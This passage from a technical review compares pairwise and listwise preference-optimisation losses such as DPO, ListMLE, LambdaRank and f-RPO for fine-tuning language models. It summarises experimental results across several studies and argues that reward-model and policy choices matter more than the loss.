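The top-two bounded loss had mixed results on other models. With Gemma-2-9B-it, it had a higher raw win rate than DPO (59.8% against 56.1%) but a lower length-controlled win rate (55.6% against 58.0%). With Mistral-7B-Instruct, it beat DPO on both measures, by 17.7 and 6.3 points, but tied with DPO on Arena-Hard at about 17%, while SimPO reached 19.3%.

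When Tang and Feng trained DPO on all the pairs implied by the top-two ranking, its length-controlled win rate fell to 33.0%, and training took 11.5 hours instead of 1.5. This looks like strong evidence against splitting rankings into pairs, but Liu and colleagues had found that using every pair could improve on sampling a single one.

The training time suggests that the policy in the all-pairs run may have trained for too long. A top-two ranking of five responses implies seven pairs, so if each pair was a separate training example, the run took roughly seven times as many optimisation steps as ordinary DPO. In *LiPO*, the pairs from one list contribute to a single step. The poor result is probably due more to the number of updates than to the pairwise assumption.

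Tang and Feng's table also includes older losses that replace the logistic rule. DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 41.2%, compared with 38.0% for IPO, 32.6% for KTO and 31.0% for SLiC-HF, which uses a hinge loss. Jin and colleagues quote earlier results for two Mistral models in which DPO also beat all three. I hesitate to attribute SLiC-HF's results to the hinge, because the method also scores responses by plain log-probability and adds a fine-tuning term. In *LiPO*, where the hinge loss used the same log-ratio as DPO, it matched the logistic loss on summaries and was 2.7 points behind on dialogue.

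### Equal optimisation steps

Haldar and colleagues compared pairwise DPO, listwise DPO (ListMLE with implicit rewards) and their own f-RPO over the same number of optimisation steps. Each step used 16 lists of five responses for the ranked losses and 160 pairs for pairwise DPO, as many as 16 such lists contain. They trained Qwen2.5 base models, which have had no instruction tuning, on 1,675 prompts with five random seeds.

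For the test they ordered five fixed responses to each of 369 new prompts by the trained policy's average log-probability per token. They then calculated the *Spearman correlation* with the reward model's order, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 on average for random ones:

| Loss | 0.5B model | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.031 | −0.043 | 0.439 |
| DPO, all pairs | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.448 |
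| Listwise DPO | 0.113 | 0.047 | 0.453 |
| f-RPO, total variation | 0.149 | 0.129 | 0.486 |
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 0.165 | 0.154 | 0.483 |

Listwise DPO beats pairwise DPO in every column, but by only 0.005 to 0.014. For the 1.5B model, the difference is about one standard error. So when data and steps are equal, replacing the pairwise loss with ListMLE improves results very little, and the f-RPO losses improve them more.

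The way the researchers built the lists makes these correlations harder to interpret. Five generators wrote the responses, and one, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, came last in 80% of the lists before filtering. Its average rank was 4.64 out of 5. A policy that only recognised this model's text and put it last, ordering the other four at random, would have a Spearman correlation of about 0.41, close to that of the untrained 7B model.

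The correlation also covers the entire order, while some developers care more about which response comes first. The 7B model picked the top response correctly 29.3% of the time before any training, 30.5% after listwise DPO, 29.8% after reverse-KL f-RPO and 28.4% after total-variation f-RPO.

The test also uses the policy's own log-probability, whereas DPO and its listwise version train the policy's log-ratio to the reference policy. A policy can therefore learn the right implicit rewards and still score poorly.

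Haldar and colleagues also had GPT-4.1-mini compare each trained model's answers on AlpacaEval with those of its own starting model:

| Loss | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 2B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listwise DPO | 56.5% | 51.3% | 68.9% | 48.6% |
| Mallows, bounded | 58.8% | 61.7% | 83.2% | 50.8% |
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 70.1% | 69.1% | 88.3% | 51.2% |
| f-RPO, total variation | 81.2% | 65.8% | 94.8% | 55.3% |

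These differences are much larger than those in the other studies, but the test left out pairwise DPO, so they don't show that ranked feedback beats pairs. All the losses also used the same learning rate, the same β and a single pass through the data, about 105 updates. Such a short run favors losses that move the policy quickly. Listwise DPO had a win rate of 48.6% on Llama 8B, slightly worse than no training, so I suspect these settings did not suit it.

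### Clean and damaged rankings

Wu and colleagues also included ordinary DPO in their test of damaged UltraFeedback rankings, and they ran the test on a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as well as the 8-billion-parameter one. These are the Kendall correlations between each policy's order and the clean rankings:

| Training rankings | 0.6B, DPO | 0.6B, ListMLE | 8B, DPO | 8B, ListMLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
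| Clean | 0.298 | 0.288 | 0.316 | 0.362 |
| 40% with a close pair swapped | 0.266 | 0.268 | 0.291 | 0.348 |
| All with a close pair swapped | 0.261 | 0.244 | 0.281 | 0.322 |
| 40% with a wrong winner | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.302 | 0.321 |
| All with a wrong winner | 0.036 | 0.119 | 0.039 | 0.103 |

The two losses perform about equally on the 0.6B model until every ranking has the wrong winner, while ListMLE is ahead throughout on the larger model. Testing only the 0.6B model would have given no reason to use ListMLE.

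The table has no error bars. Its DPO runs use "chosen–rejected comparisons", which may mean one pair from each list instead of all six. If so, ListMLE's advantage on the 8B model again comes partly from using more responses. The last row is consistent with this, because a ranking with a false winner still contains correct information about the other three responses, while a single pair built around that winner does not.

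### Do longer lists help?

In *LiPO*, most losses performed better when the list grew beyond two responses, but only LambdaRank kept improving steadily up to eight. Jin and colleagues found that the contrastive loss on Mistral also performed better with longer lists, though each increase in length helped less. Haldar and colleagues report that both Spearman correlation and top-response accuracy rose on Qwen2.5-1.5B as they ranked more responses.

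Two other results are less encouraging for longer lists. Tang and Feng trained the best-of-several version of their bounded loss on lists of two, three and five responses. The raw win rates were 48.7%, 50.5% and 51.2%, with standard errors of 1.7 points, and the length-controlled rates were 39.3%, 40.3% and 39.2%. Training time rose from 1.5 to 3.5 hours. When Wu and colleagues had the current policy write new responses during training, ListMLE did no better with four responses than with two. GPT-4 preferred the 8B model's answers to the data set's chosen ones 23.8% of the time with four and 25.0% with two. For the 0.6B model, the figures were 5.9% and 7.8%. Wu and colleagues suggest that ranking four responses requires finer distinctions than the reward model can reliably make.

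The studies may disagree partly because they chose their two responses differently. Tang and Feng used the best and worst of five samples, so their shorter list kept the main benefit of sampling widely. Jin and colleagues sampled only two responses for their pairwise runs. I suspect that generating more candidates matters more than passing all of them to the loss, although Wu and colleagues' result shows that the benefit of generating more depends on a reward model that can tell the candidates apart.

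### The loss beside everything else

Several of these experiments also changed something other than the loss, which gives a rough scale for its importance:

| What changed | Effect on win rate, in points |
|---|---|
| LambdaRank's weights added to the all-pairs loss, T5-large | +1.2 and +3.1 |
| An 11-billion-parameter policy instead of T5-large, same all-pairs loss | +15.3 and +24.0 |
| Best instead of worst of three losses, Mistral | 3.2 to 5.7 |
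| FsfairX instead of LLM-Blender, same loss, Mistral | +0.9 to +10.3 |
| Responses sampled during training instead of a fixed data set, DPO, Mistral | +3.8 and −6.4 |

The first two rows are raw win rates from *LiPO*, and the rest are length-controlled win rates from Jin and colleagues. The third row overstates the effect of the loss, because the best and worst losses were chosen after the results were known. The better reward model raised the score in all six of its comparisons, by 7.6 points on average. The last row is the least reliable, because its figures for fixed data come from models that another group trained.

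On the 11-billion-parameter policy, LambdaRank scored 1.4 points higher than the logistic loss on summaries and 1.0 higher on dialogue, but the intervals overlapped. A developer with a fixed budget would probably gain more by spending it on the reward model or the policy first.

A poor choice of loss can still make results much worse. The losses that score each response separately did about 20 points worse in *LiPO*, and the graded softmax did 8.5 points worse on summaries and 15.9 on dialogue. The differences are small among the logistic, hinge, ListMLE and LambdaRank losses, which are all designed to put responses in the right order by comparing them.

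### Whose preferences the labels contain

Of these experiments, only the small OpenAssistant test trained on lists that people had ranked. The UltraFeedback annotations come from GPT-4, and the other rankings come from reward models.

A reward model that gives each response a fixed score always ranks the responses in the same order. It therefore produces no 73.1% majority that Bradley–Terry could account for, and no second ranking that could contradict Plackett–Luce. Any loss that compares responses can fit such an order, so the experiments measure how fast and how far each loss moves the policy towards responses the reward model scores highly. Haldar and colleagues filtered out close scores, which also removed the cases where human raters would be most likely to disagree.

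Copying the reward model more closely helps only to the extent that the reward model is right. In *LiPO*, the reward model preferred the logistic policy's summaries to the target texts 88.5% of the time, while PaLM 2 preferred them 67.1% of the time. Some of that gap may come from general differences between the two judges' standards, but some probably comes from the policy learning preferences specific to the reward model.

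Testing a ranking assumption would require repeated human votes on the same responses. Researchers could fit each loss to some of the votes and check its predictions on the rest, for instance whether people choose the better response 73.1% of the time when the fitted gap is 1. For ListMLE, they could collect full rankings and separate pairwise votes on the same responses and see whether both lead to the same rewards. They can't check either from a win rate on AlpacaEval, because a loss with a false assumption about raters may still train a policy that writes better answers.
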